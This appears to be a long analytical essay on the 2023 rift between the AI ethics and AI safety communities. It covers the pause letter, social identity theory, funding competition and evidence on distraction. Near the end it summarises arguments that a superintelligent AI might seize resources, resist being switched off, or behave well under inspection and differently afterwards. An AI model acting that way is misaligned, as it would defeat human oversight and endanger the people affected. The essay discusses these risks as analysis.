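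On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, records that the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference". It also cites Whittaker's observation that some leading signatories ran the companies that could have paused.

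The last document of the series, a statement from the FAccT conference, was calmer. More than 150 researchers and policy specialists, including Gebru, signed it in June. According to VentureBeat, they welcomed "the growing calls" for AI that protects the public and asked politicians to use existing tools for auditing and designing AI.

### What the pause letter and the reply both wanted

The reply appeared only days after the pause letter, and its four signatories had plainly read it closely. Set side by side, the two documents look like this:

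| | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Who should not decide alone** | "Unelected tech leaders" | "A few privileged individuals" |
| **AI-generated media** | Watermarks and records of origin | The same |
| **Responsibility for harm** | Legal liability, outside audits, new regulators | Accountability for the builders, with transparency |
| **Main dangers** | Loss of control over ever more capable systems, propaganda, lost jobs | Exploited workers, taken data, synthetic media, concentrated power |
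| **What to do first** | Stop the largest training runs | Regulate what companies are already doing |

The top three rows would make a reasonable joint programme, but some readers have overstated the agreement on the pause itself. Chomanski (2023), in *Pauses, parrots, and poor arguments*, read the reply as supporting a pause but rejecting the institute's reasons for it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) counts "broad support" for the moratorium as common ground. The four researchers did write that it was time to act, but they also rejected the idea that AI's development is a path "where our only choice is how fast to run", which suggests that they did not want a six-month slowdown.

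The four researchers also had a practical reason to be indifferent to the proposed pause. It covered only new training runs, so companies could go on selling all their existing systems, and the reply was about the data, labour practices and output of those systems. A six-month pause would have served the institute's aim of preventing a more dangerous model from existing, but it would have done nothing for the researchers' aim of changing how companies behaved.

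They also differed over language. The institute wrote of "powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could understand. The four researchers argued that such phrases lead people to imagine a sentient being behind the text, and so to trust the machine too readily and blame it for what its makers did. The two groups disagreed about what a language model is, so a more polite exchange would not have settled the dispute.

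### How social identity theory works

Tajfel and Turner published the theory in 1979, partly to explain why groups discriminate when they have nothing to fight over. It begins with categorisation, in which people sort themselves and others into groups and, in doing so, exaggerate how alike the members of each group are and how much the groups differ. Identification comes next, when someone adopts a group as part of who they are, so an insult to the group feels like an insult to them.

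People judge their group's standing by comparing it with other groups, usually rivals that resemble it. Supporters of a football club, for example, compare it with the club across town. Because people want to think well of themselves, they look for comparisons that favor their own group. Tajfel and Turner called the result positive distinctiveness.

According to Tajfel and Turner, members of a group that compares poorly with another can leave, compete directly, or change the standard of comparison. For instance, a researcher whose community gets fewer headlines may point out that it speaks for people whom AI has already harmed. The theory is about why people raise one true point rather than another, so it applies even if the researcher is right.

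### Boys, dots and paintings

The experiments came before the theory. In *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and Flament (1971) tried to find out how little it takes for people to favour their own group. They planned to start with groups so meaningless that nobody would discriminate, then add factors such as friendship or competition until somebody did. But participants discriminated even in the meaningless groups, so the researchers never added the other factors.

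In the first experiment, 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from a school in Bristol guessed how many dots they saw on a screen. The researchers assigned the boys to groups at random, but told each boy privately that he had been grouped by whether his guesses were high or low, or by how accurate they were. Each boy then filled in a booklet that divided small sums of money between two other boys, identified only by code number and group. He could never give money to himself. When the two recipients were from different groups, most boys gave more to the one from their own.

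A second experiment, with 48 boys, used a supposed preference for the painters Klee and Kandinsky. Its aim was to find out what the boys were trying to achieve. In one of the booklet's grids they had to choose one of thirteen pairs of payments, running between these extremes:

| Choice | Own group's member | Other group's member | Own group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Widest gap** | 7 | 1 | +6 |
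| **Equality** | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| **Most money for both** | 19 | 25 | −6 |

Each step down the grid gives the boy's own group one more point and the other group two more. A boy who cared only about his group's income, or who wanted to take as much as possible from the experimenters, would choose 19 and 25. A boy who picks 7 and 1 gives up 12 of the 19 points his group could have had in order to keep it ahead of the other group.

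The researchers also offered the same grid with the rows exchanged, so that a boy's own side could get 25 while the other got 19. In that version, the choice that paid his side the most also gave it the biggest lead. A boy who wanted only money for his side would pick the highest payment both times, so any move away from it in the first version measured how much he cared about the gap. Most boys compromised between fairness and favouritism rather than making the extreme choice, but they did give up some money for their own group because they wanted it to be ahead. Billig and Tajfel (1973) later told participants openly that chance had decided their groups, and they still favoured their own.

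### Why a similar group can be the greater threat

Marilynn Brewer (1991) added the idea of optimal distinctiveness, which holds that people want both to belong and to be different from others, and that these wishes conflict. Groups keep people's loyalty when they are large enough to satisfy the first wish and exclusive enough to satisfy the second. A very different group does not threaten that balance, but one that does nearly the same work under nearly the same name may absorb the original group.

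The footnote in the pause letter listed four prominent critics of AI hype with Bostrom, under a letter they had not seen, when journalists were starting to treat everyone worried about AI as one movement. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, defended the footnote by saying that to cite someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". On Brewer's account, the critics would want to make the difference between the two groups plain, especially as their lists of demands overlapped more. Tactful reassurance could even make matters worse. When the institute called present and future harms "not mutually exclusive challenges" in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on the same day as the reply, the wording was friendly but could also sound like an offer to take over.

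The evidence that similar groups try harder to set themselves apart is mixed. Jetten, Spears and Postmes (2004) combined the experiments and found no such tendency overall, but did find it among people who identified strongly with their group. This would fit the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics, whose loudest participants built one of the two fields. It gives no reason to expect the same reaction from a doctoral student who publishes at FAccT but doesn't identify strongly with the field.

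### What the theory explains about the letters

Some of what people wrote in 2023 makes more sense as group behaviour than as argument, because it was about who stood behind the letter's demand. The letter doesn't mention space travel, but the reply describes the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as a "longtermist organization" that looks forward to colonising space and creating trillions of digital people. Axbom's *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) reproduces the passage. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying that the letter set out a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI". Others suspected Musk of trying to slow his competitors. He had given the institute $10 million in 2015, and his foundation was its largest listed donor in 2021. Tegmark called the suspicion "quite hilarious" and said Musk had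 no part in drafting the letter.

The four researchers' handling of shared demands also fits the boundary-work explanation. They had proposed watermarking before the institute did, so they could have presented the letter as belated support for their own programme. Instead, they mentioned the overlap in half a sentence and used the rest of it to criticise the hype. People normally welcome new supporters of a policy they care about, even confused ones, but they have reason not to if they want to keep their group separate from those supporters.

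A later example of categorisation appears in Gebru and Torres's essay on TESCREAL. Häggström, who signed the pause letter, points out that they quoted Hinton's remark that superhuman AI is a more serious threat than bias but omitted its last fourteen words, in which Hinton agreed with them that bias is urgent too. Häggström calls the cut malicious, though the motive can't be known. *Measuring the Machine* categorises people just as coarsely when it calls both documents the "Pause letters", since the second did not call for a pause.

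Safety advocates also behaved like a group, though they had less to be angry about. Hinton's remark on CNN compared the two sides' concerns by existential seriousness, the one measure on which his side was bound to win. Bristow and colleagues cite members of the safety community who gloated about the attention their ideas got, which is hard to explain as concern for humanity.

### What it leaves unexplained

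The complaint about Hinton is partly tribal, but it also rests on facts about his conduct. Gebru had lost a job after criticising the technology that Hinton now called dangerous, and Hinton had been in a strong position to help. If someone kept quiet when speaking up was risky, colleagues may reasonably wonder how he will behave next time. Social identity theory can explain how the grievance spread to people who had never met either of them, but it isn't needed to explain why the grievance arose.

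It also doesn't explain the specific objections. In 2021, two years before the letter, the four researchers had already warned against describing language models as minds. Mitchell said it was unclear which systems counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", a fair point that the institute tried to address by suggesting a limit on the computation used in a training run. A UC Irvine researcher who had studied how language models work for five or six years declined to sign because the letter lacked "concrete, real dangers and actionable plans". Murray reports that this researcher worried that models seem more reliable than they are and so end up in critical uses. The researcher's technical work had led to much the same verdict as the reply's.

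The objection to longtermism is partly guilt by association, but the association is real. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff, who are not hostile to the safety community, name transhumanism, the hope for a "post-human" future, as the first major component of its culture. If an organisation gives enormous weight to people who do not yet exist, readers can reasonably ask whether that has shaped its priorities. Yet many signatories wanted liability, audits and a pause without caring at all about the far future.

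For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote to 143 people, mostly early signatories of the letter. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 of the contributors. Almost nobody had signed in the hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and thought the present danger was the one to deal with. Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the famous names would attract attention. The signatories worried about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies, concerns much like those in the reply.

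The sample is small and self-selected, with extra invitations to people at MIT, so it can't show what 27,565 signatories believed. But it is enough to show that many of the people who signed did not fit the critics' picture of the letter as a longtermist document. It also shows that beliefs about AI did not decide everything, since Vardi's would have put him on the same side as Bender and Gebru. They disagreed about tactics, specifically whether a flawed letter with a large audience was better than none. Vardi valued a public statement by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The four researchers thought the same publicity would teach the public to fear the wrong thing.

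### From schoolboys to professional fields

Psychologists have repeated the minimal group experiments many times, with adults and in several countries, and they usually find the favouritism again, though how to interpret it is less settled. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) combined 212 results on cooperation, including some from real groups, and found that people favoured their own group modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was larger when people's payments depended on one another. When Karp and colleagues (1993) gave participants a fixed payment, so that nobody could expect favours in return, the favouritism disappeared. The Bristol boys may have favoured their own side because they reasonably guessed that it would favour them. If so, what looks like identity is partly an expectation of mutual help, which in a profession means invitations, references and jobs.

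Giving strangers less money is also much milder than despising them. When Amélie Mummendey and colleagues (1992) asked people to distribute unpleasant noise instead of the money Tajfel had used, most of the bias vanished. Without some further cause, people seem to be a little kinder to their own group but don't go out of their way to hurt the other. Merely belonging to different groups is therefore a poor explanation for the letters' accusations of fearmongering and bad faith. The evidence for the theory's claims about self-esteem is also mixed. Rubin and Hewstone (1998) found some support for the idea that discriminating raises self-esteem, but little for the idea that low self-esteem makes people discriminate.

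In-group favouritism may depend on the number of groups. When Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995) divided participants into three groups instead of two, it did not appear. If the AI debate has three or more camps, experiments with two groups may therefore not apply to it. But newspapers in 2023 mostly described two camps, and people may respond to the division they read about.

The largest difficulty is that Tajfel's team removed everything that makes up a profession. The boys had not chosen their groups and did not know who else was in them, and membership carried no beliefs. The results are striking because a group label alone was still enough to produce bias. In AI ethics and AI safety, membership and belief usually come together, so laboratory results cannot show how much of the bias in 2023 came from group membership.

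### People who signed across the line

Several people with a professional interest in ethics signed the pause letter. Danielle Allen directed Harvard's centre for ethics, and Raja Chatila was an emeritus professor of AI and technology ethics in Paris. In the same week, Marc Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to halt new GPT releases.

The robot ethicist Alan Winfield signed the letter for reasons that could almost all have come from the reply. He told Struckman and Kupiec he was angry that Kenyan content moderators saw traumatic material for hours a day on low pay and without psychological support. He also objected that large companies were growing rich on publicly funded science, and he thought it absurd to build ever bigger AI systems during a climate emergency.

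Social identity theory predicts that people with weaker ties to a group cross its boundary more easily. Winfield, Chatila and Allen fit this prediction, since they came from robot ethics and political philosophy rather than the circle around FAccT. But the explanation is a little too convenient if everyone who crossed turns out never to have been a full member. Shiri Dori-Hacohen is harder for the theory to explain. She had co-written a paper for the ethics conference AIES arguing that existing AI could contribute to existential risk, and the institute cited it in the letter. She told Reuters that she agreed with parts of the letter but not with its use of her research, because AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make such risks worse. She judged the letter point by point, as the substantive disagreement account would predict.

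The other prediction is that groups treat their own deviants more harshly than outsiders. Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens (1988) called this the black sheep effect, after finding that Belgian students rated an unlikeable Belgian student lower than an unlikeable North African one. One passage in the reply fits this prediction. Its four signatories were "not surprised" by the institute but "dismayed" at the number of computing professionals who had signed the institute's letter. However, they named none of those professionals, and people would also feel dismayed if colleagues they respected had simply made a bad mistake.

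Bristow and colleagues note that people with mixed loyalties can act as "surprising validators", whose support makes one side's views credible to the other. Alondra Nelson tried to play this role in June. After signing the FAccT statement, she posted the view of a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" deserve urgent attention. Few people were better placed to say so, since after the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights ethics researchers had no reason to doubt her commitment to their concerns. Winfield's signature did less to bring the two sides together, because he was one of thousands who signed a letter someone else had written, and his reasons became public only when two students asked for them.

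## Competition for money and public attention

When Geoffrey Hinton appeared on the front page of the *New York Times* in May 2023, his critics on the ethics side objected to both his opinions and the size of his audience. According to the status competition account, the audience mattered more, because grants, recognition and officials' attention are scarce. Sociologists have studied such competition among scientists, campaigners and public problems. Their theories all treat scarcity as a cause of conflict, but differ on whether more money would end it.

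### What researchers compete for

In *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès*, Bourdieu (1975) described a science as a field, a set of positions whose holders compete for a monopoly of scientific authority. This authority is both technical ability and social power, which Bourdieu thought were inseparable. Scientists who argue about which method is best are therefore also arguing about who gets to judge methods. They also tend to have no audience except their competitors, so they have to convince people who may have reasons to dislike a new result.

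Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety can also gain authority from ministers, journalists and donors. A researcher whom the rival community ignores can appeal directly to these outsiders, and the rivals may well resent it.

Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly noticed that when a famous scientist and an unknown one wrote a paper together, or made the same discovery separately, the famous one got most of the credit. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have receive more. Early in his career, one physicist was irritated when a famous scientist got the credit for something he had also worked out. Later he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

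Researchers who receive credit get better facilities, which give them more chances to earn credit. In *Matthew effect (in science)*, Kalandadze extends the term to funding. Bol and colleagues (2018) compared Dutch researchers who had narrowly won an early-career grant with those who had narrowly missed one. Over the next eight years, the winners raised more than twice as much money.

Some of the scarcity is permanent. The French Academy has forty seats, so Merton used "the 41st chair" for people who deserved a place and never got one, such as Descartes, Molière and Proust. An unusually talented generation leaves more such people without a seat. The comparison with Hinton and Gebru is loose, because they warned of different dangers and were not rivals for one discovery. Merton also saw a benefit in fame, because a chemist reads about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals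 and a well-known name helps an important paper get noticed. Hinton's name may likewise have drawn attention to AI's dangers in general from editors who would otherwise have ignored them.

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk model social problems as competing for space in arenas such as newspapers and legislatures. Each arena has a carrying capacity, since a newspaper has a limited number of columns and a committee can hold only so many hearings. Dramatic problems get in more easily but need fresh drama to stay. Attention in one arena can also spread to another, as when a front-page story prompts a hearing that leads to more stories. Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (2008) found that blogs had added capacity and given outsiders a better chance of being heard. The time ministers have for meetings has not grown in the same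 way.

Extinction is more dramatic than a biased credit score, so it should get public attention first. In the model's terms, Häggström left open whether a scare about extinction increases the total attention to AI by enough to make up for ethics researchers' smaller share of it.

### What should happen when money grows

*Social Movement Industries* (Zald and McCarthy, 1979) examines campaign organisations with similar goals. These organisations have reason to cooperate, but they also compete for money and loyalty from the same supporters. The paper's first hypothesis is that conflict between them increases as spare resources decline. Its example is the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, and its legal defence fund, which split off in 1957 for tax reasons but kept the initials. For twenty-two years, donors confused the two and often gave to the wrong one. The dispute between the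 two organisations grew more strident as money for civil rights groups shrank, and the NAACP decided to try to stop the fund from using its initials in fundraising appeals.

For AI, the prediction depends on where the money comes from. If both communities draw on one fixed pot, every dollar for one is a dollar lost to the other, and hostility should be high. If the pot grows, both can gain and hostility should fall. If they have separate pots, one side's grants cost the other nothing, and they should have little reason to fight over money even when both are poor. (Realistic conflict theory, in psychology, makes a similar prediction about groups in general.)

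Zald and McCarthy also thought that richer organisations take on new issues, which brings them into competition with groups they had not competed with before. Growth can therefore start conflicts as well as end them. More money also does not ease competition for limited forms of recognition, such as the forty seats of the French Academy in Merton's example.

### Who has given what

The largest sums come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. The only figure for 2023 is an outside estimate of about $46 million, which Longterm Wiki repeats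 from an overview on LessWrong. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, has forecasts for the other private funders.

On the ethics side, the MacArthur Foundation and nine other American foundations, including Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI in October 2025, a five-year, $500 million pledge for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Earlier funding was much smaller. DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, began in 2021 with money from the MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. The Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded to campaign against biased AI, relied on many of the same donors.

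| Date | Funder | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2019** | Ford Foundation | $0.21M | One early grant to the Algorithmic Justice League |
| **2021** | Five foundations | $3.7M | DAIR's founding money |
| **2023** | Open Philanthropy | About $46M | AI safety spending that year, by an outside estimate |
| **April 2023** | UK government | £100M | Initial budget of the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute |
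| **August 2023** | Ford Foundation | $2.4M | Grants to the Algorithmic Justice League (three years) and DAIR (two years) |
| **November 2023** | Ten US foundations | Over $200M | A pledge for work on AI's present harms, with no timetable |
| **2024** | US Congress | Up to $10M | One year's budget for the US AI Safety Institute |
| **2024** | Open Philanthropy | $168M | Commitments to technical safety, security and training new people |
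| **2025** | Coefficient Giving | $351M | The same |
| **October 2025** | Humanity AI | $500M | A pledge by ten foundations over five years |
| **2026** | Coefficient Giving | Over $1B | Expected commitments, in the same areas as in 2024 |
| **2026** | Longview Philanthropy | $350M | A forecast of AI safety money it gives or directs |
| **2026** | OpenAI Foundation | $250M | A forecast of its AI safety grants |

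The bulletin's forecasts for all safety funders in 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, compared with roughly $550 million in 2025. Both totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another.

The amounts in the table cannot meaningfully be added together. Some commitments cover several years, such as the more than $70 million that Coefficient Giving's staff recommended for Redwood Research over two years and the $68 million for Epoch AI over three. Pledges may take even longer to reach recipients. Totals can also differ for the same funder in the same year. The bulletin gives $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, $49 million more than the funder's own total, because it adds up the public grants of two funds that do not match the funder's categories.

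Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about twenty times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, roughly three to four times the $168 million that Coefficient Giving itself committed in 2024. Yet the same article says the field's funding is concentrated in Coefficient Giving and its main donor. Either other donors gave more than most people assume, or the estimate covers work that the $168 million leaves out.

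Funding for AI ethics is even harder to count. Humanity AI funds a lot of work that researchers at FAccT would not call AI ethics, such as protecting artists' work from theft. In September 2026, it invited American nonprofits to apply for $10 million for community projects in education, labour and the arts, and encouraged applicants who had never thought they had a role in shaping AI (Humanity AI, 2026). Lists of grants also leave out the university salaries that support many ethics researchers. The safety figures likewise leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

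### A bigger budget and a smaller share

One side's funding can grow while its share of the total shrinks. Suppose ethics funders gave $50 million in 2024 (an invented figure, since nobody has a reliable one) and by 2026 Humanity AI added $100 million a year. If we count only Coefficient Giving's commitments as safety funding, rounding those for 2026 to $1 billion, the ethics budget would triple to $150 million, but its share of the combined total would fall from 23% to 13%. Ethics would have needed about $298 million in 2026 to keep its original share.

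The result does not depend much on the invented figure, because on these assumptions the share falls whenever AI ethics started with more than about $20 million.

Zald and McCarthy emphasise the size of an organisation's budget, because an organisation that can pay its staff has less reason to attack a neighbouring one. Bourdieu and Merton give more weight to its share of the total, because authority depends on rank. Theories of status competition therefore predict resentment in this example even though nobody has lost a grant. Resentment can also have a practical cause. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. An ethics centre that wants to hire the same machine learning graduates then has to spend some of its larger budget on matching those offers.

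The two communities get their money from largely separate donors, which should make direct fights over grants rare. Ethics organisations, for example, were never likely to get the money that Open Philanthropy gave to Redwood Research. Donors also care who else is funding a group. Coefficient Giving says that policy groups benefit from funders who fit their politics, and that many of its top grantees want most of their money to come from elsewhere. Both kinds of separation may be weakening. Coefficient Giving reported that in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than its main one, more than twice as much as the year before.

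Much larger sums may be on the way. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth about $130 billion. Neither fortune is clearly meant for just one of the two communities. Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the company, and it has suggested the fund might address AI's effects on jobs, a subject ethics researchers have studied for years. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that share $50 million for work ranging from journalism to help with disability benefits.

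A shared fund this large could start the competition that separate donors had mostly prevented, or it could be so large that the groups see no point in competing. Some ethics organisations will not want the money. Gebru founded DAIR to do research "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence". If DAIR accepted a grant from an AI company's fund, it would gain money but lose some of the independence that gives it authority, which in Bourdieu's terms is trading one kind of resource for another.

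### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Ethics researchers' main complaint about public attention is that talk of extinction draws it away from people AI is already harming. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That October, Buolamwini said that putting hypothetical dangers first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replied that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but doing so may still draw attention away from present harms.

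*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps and questions each one. For example, critics say that warnings of all-powerful AI feed hype and investment. The paper argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that more investment need not mean less work on present harms. It accepts that talk of extinction could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms.

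In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk from AI changes what the public worries about. They published their hypotheses in advance and ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants came from an online panel, with samples balanced for gender and political ideology.

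The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity, about immediate harms or about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in subject. The fourth group read nothing. In the first study, everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they instead rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter, and in the third they rated all three. After the extinction headlines, ratings changed as follows:

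| What people rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5)** | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| **AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5)** | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| **Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10)** | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| **Impact of immediate harm (1–10)** | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction a few would probably have looked significant by chance.

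The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. In the first study, they also made people more worried about immediate harm, the opposite of distraction. The only result that supports the critics is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. The drop narrowly missed significance after correction, but it did not reappear in the larger third study. In that study, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair and slightly weaker than the claim in their title.

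Advocates of AI safety have encountered the same public priorities. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, concluded that warnings of extinction had not mobilised people for long. They found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern, so if the two communities are competing for public concern, AI ethics has been winning.

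Hoes and Gilardi tested only one way distraction could happen. Their results therefore do not justify the conclusion of a LessWrong post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, that the distraction claim "simply is not true". People who rate risks one at a time can rate them all highly, but a government with one bill to write has to choose. The participants also read the extinction headlines once, in addition to their usual news. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about bias, and readers who never see the bias story cannot say how much it would have worried them.

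Studies of news coverage are therefore more relevant to Hilgartner and Bosk's model. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's 2023 study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often has existential themes. That fits the idea that editors like drama, but it does not show whether alarm displaced other coverage. To find out, someone would have to count stories about discrimination and working conditions before and after the spring of 2023, and compare the change with coverage of technology generally.

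### How officials and funders choose

Public concern about a problem can stay the same while officials shift their attention elsewhere. Suppose a ministry has ten analysts working on biased hiring software, and the minister reads about extinction risk from AI and moves six of them to study loss of control. Voters may still rank bias first in every poll, but only four analysts now work on it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in funding or regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

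Governments' behaviour gives the critics some support. At the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks covered topics connected with existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with bias and misinformation. That choice may have been sensible, since a summit is a rare chance to discuss dangers that cross borders, but the agenda still gave most of its limited space for risks to one community's concerns.

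In the same week, though, President Biden's executive order addressed both communities' concerns, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Carrying capacity explains the difference quite well, because a summit lasts two days, while an executive order can have as many sections as its drafters like.

The clearest loss for ethics came in February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. The government cited crime and national security, so fear of extinction was probably not the main reason for the change. Officials can drop a subject for political reasons, and the community that works on it may still blame its nearest rival.

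### Whether the timing fits

Complaints about diverted resources began before either side pulled ahead in funding. If competition for money caused the hostility, the quarrel should have grown worse when money was short or when one side pulled ahead. In 2016, when the safety community had very little money, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* that misplaced fears about AI could divert resources. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) also said that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing problems. Piper and Aaronson described the hostility in the same year.

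The FTX Future Fund's short life is a small test of whether money drove the rivalry. The fund opened in early 2022 and brought the safety community a sudden supply of new money, which might explain some of that year's resentment. But the quarrel did not ease after the fund collapsed in November, and within six months it was front-page news.

The best-known ethics organisations did not obviously lose funding in 2023 either. The Ford Foundation's grants to DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League that August were larger than its earlier ones, and the pledge of more than $200 million followed in November. Foundations take months to decide, so the August grants may reflect their thinking before the open letters. Smaller organisations may also have fared worse. Still, it's hard to find a loss of funding that would explain the anger that spring.

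The years since then are a better test of whether the share of funding matters. Coefficient Giving's commitments are on course to be about six times as high in 2026 as in 2024, and ethics funding has almost certainly not kept pace. If relative funding were the main cause, relations should now be far worse than in 2023. Harsh criticism continues, as *Whose Safety?* shows, but some groups from both communities have also begun making joint demands. Nobody has measured the hostility year by year, so a moderate rise could have gone unnoticed, but a sixfold rise probably would have been noticed.

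The timing of the quarrel fits competition for public attention better than competition for money. The quarrel became public just as journalists and heads of government began to take extinction seriously, and much of what ethics researchers wrote in spring 2023 was about who was getting heard. But the release of GPT-4 that March also gave both sides new reasons to argue about what AI could do. Because public attention and disagreement about AI's abilities grew in the same weeks, the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the quarrel.

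Ethics researchers' complaints may also have affected funding. The ten foundations made their pledge to address present harms in November 2023, after ethics researchers had spent half a year saying loudly that everyone was ignoring those harms. If the publicity helped persuade donors, the quarrel, whatever its cause, helped the ethics side, which had seemed to be losing.

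## What the two research literatures disagree about

Much of the quarrel is predictable from what members of each community believe, even without knowing about their funders or friendships. Häggström points out that if AI poses no risk of extinction, there is a strong case for moving resources to other problems, but if it does, trying to silence the people who warn about it is a mistake. Meredith Whittaker has called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Two people who disagree about whether the danger is real have a reason to oppose each other's work even if they like each other. They are also likely to disagree about other questions, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the rest.

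### Five disagreements

The most obvious disagreement is about how capable AI will become, and how soon. Häggström's argument for taking extinction seriously has three steps. First, it is possible to build a machine far better than any person at the skills needed to take over the world, since evolution searches crudely and is unlikely to have produced the best possible brain. Second, companies may build such a machine fairly soon, especially once AI can speed up its own development by doing AI research. Third, unless its makers get its goals right, the machine may put those goals ahead of human welfare, because almost any goal gives it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Häggström admits that nobody has proved the third step. Ethics researchers tend to judge AI by what it does now and to expect future systems to be similar.

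One reply is that people would have many chances to stop such a machine. They could decide not to build it, keep it away from weapons, or turn it off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* doubts that people could stop it once it exists, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than them at planning and persuasion. That leaves the chances to act beforehand, and the paper suggests reading the 2023 pause letter as an attempt to use one of them. The paper's answer will not persuade anyone who thinks a superintelligence is impossible, since it assumes one.

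The communities also disagree about what evidence is enough to act on. Ethics researchers typically start from harms that people have already suffered, while safety researchers often try to anticipate harms. Safety researchers argue that humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligence, so waiting for proof would leave it too late to act. But a conclusion becomes less certain with each uncertain step it depends on. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is about 33%. Even a much smaller chance of extinction would justify considerable precaution, though, so doubts about individual steps are not enough to dismiss the case for acting.

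The two literatures also disagree about whether harm comes from the AI system or from the institutions that build and use it. In a WIRED interview in September 2026, which Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Timnit Gebru mocked companies' talk of models that "went rogue" by asking, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly, not whether it was sentient. This is a good argument about blame, but it is weaker as engineering advice, because many safety researchers fear that an AI system could behave well during an inspection and differently afterwards, which a bridge cannot do. A company that accepted full responsibility would still have to find out how to prevent that behavior.

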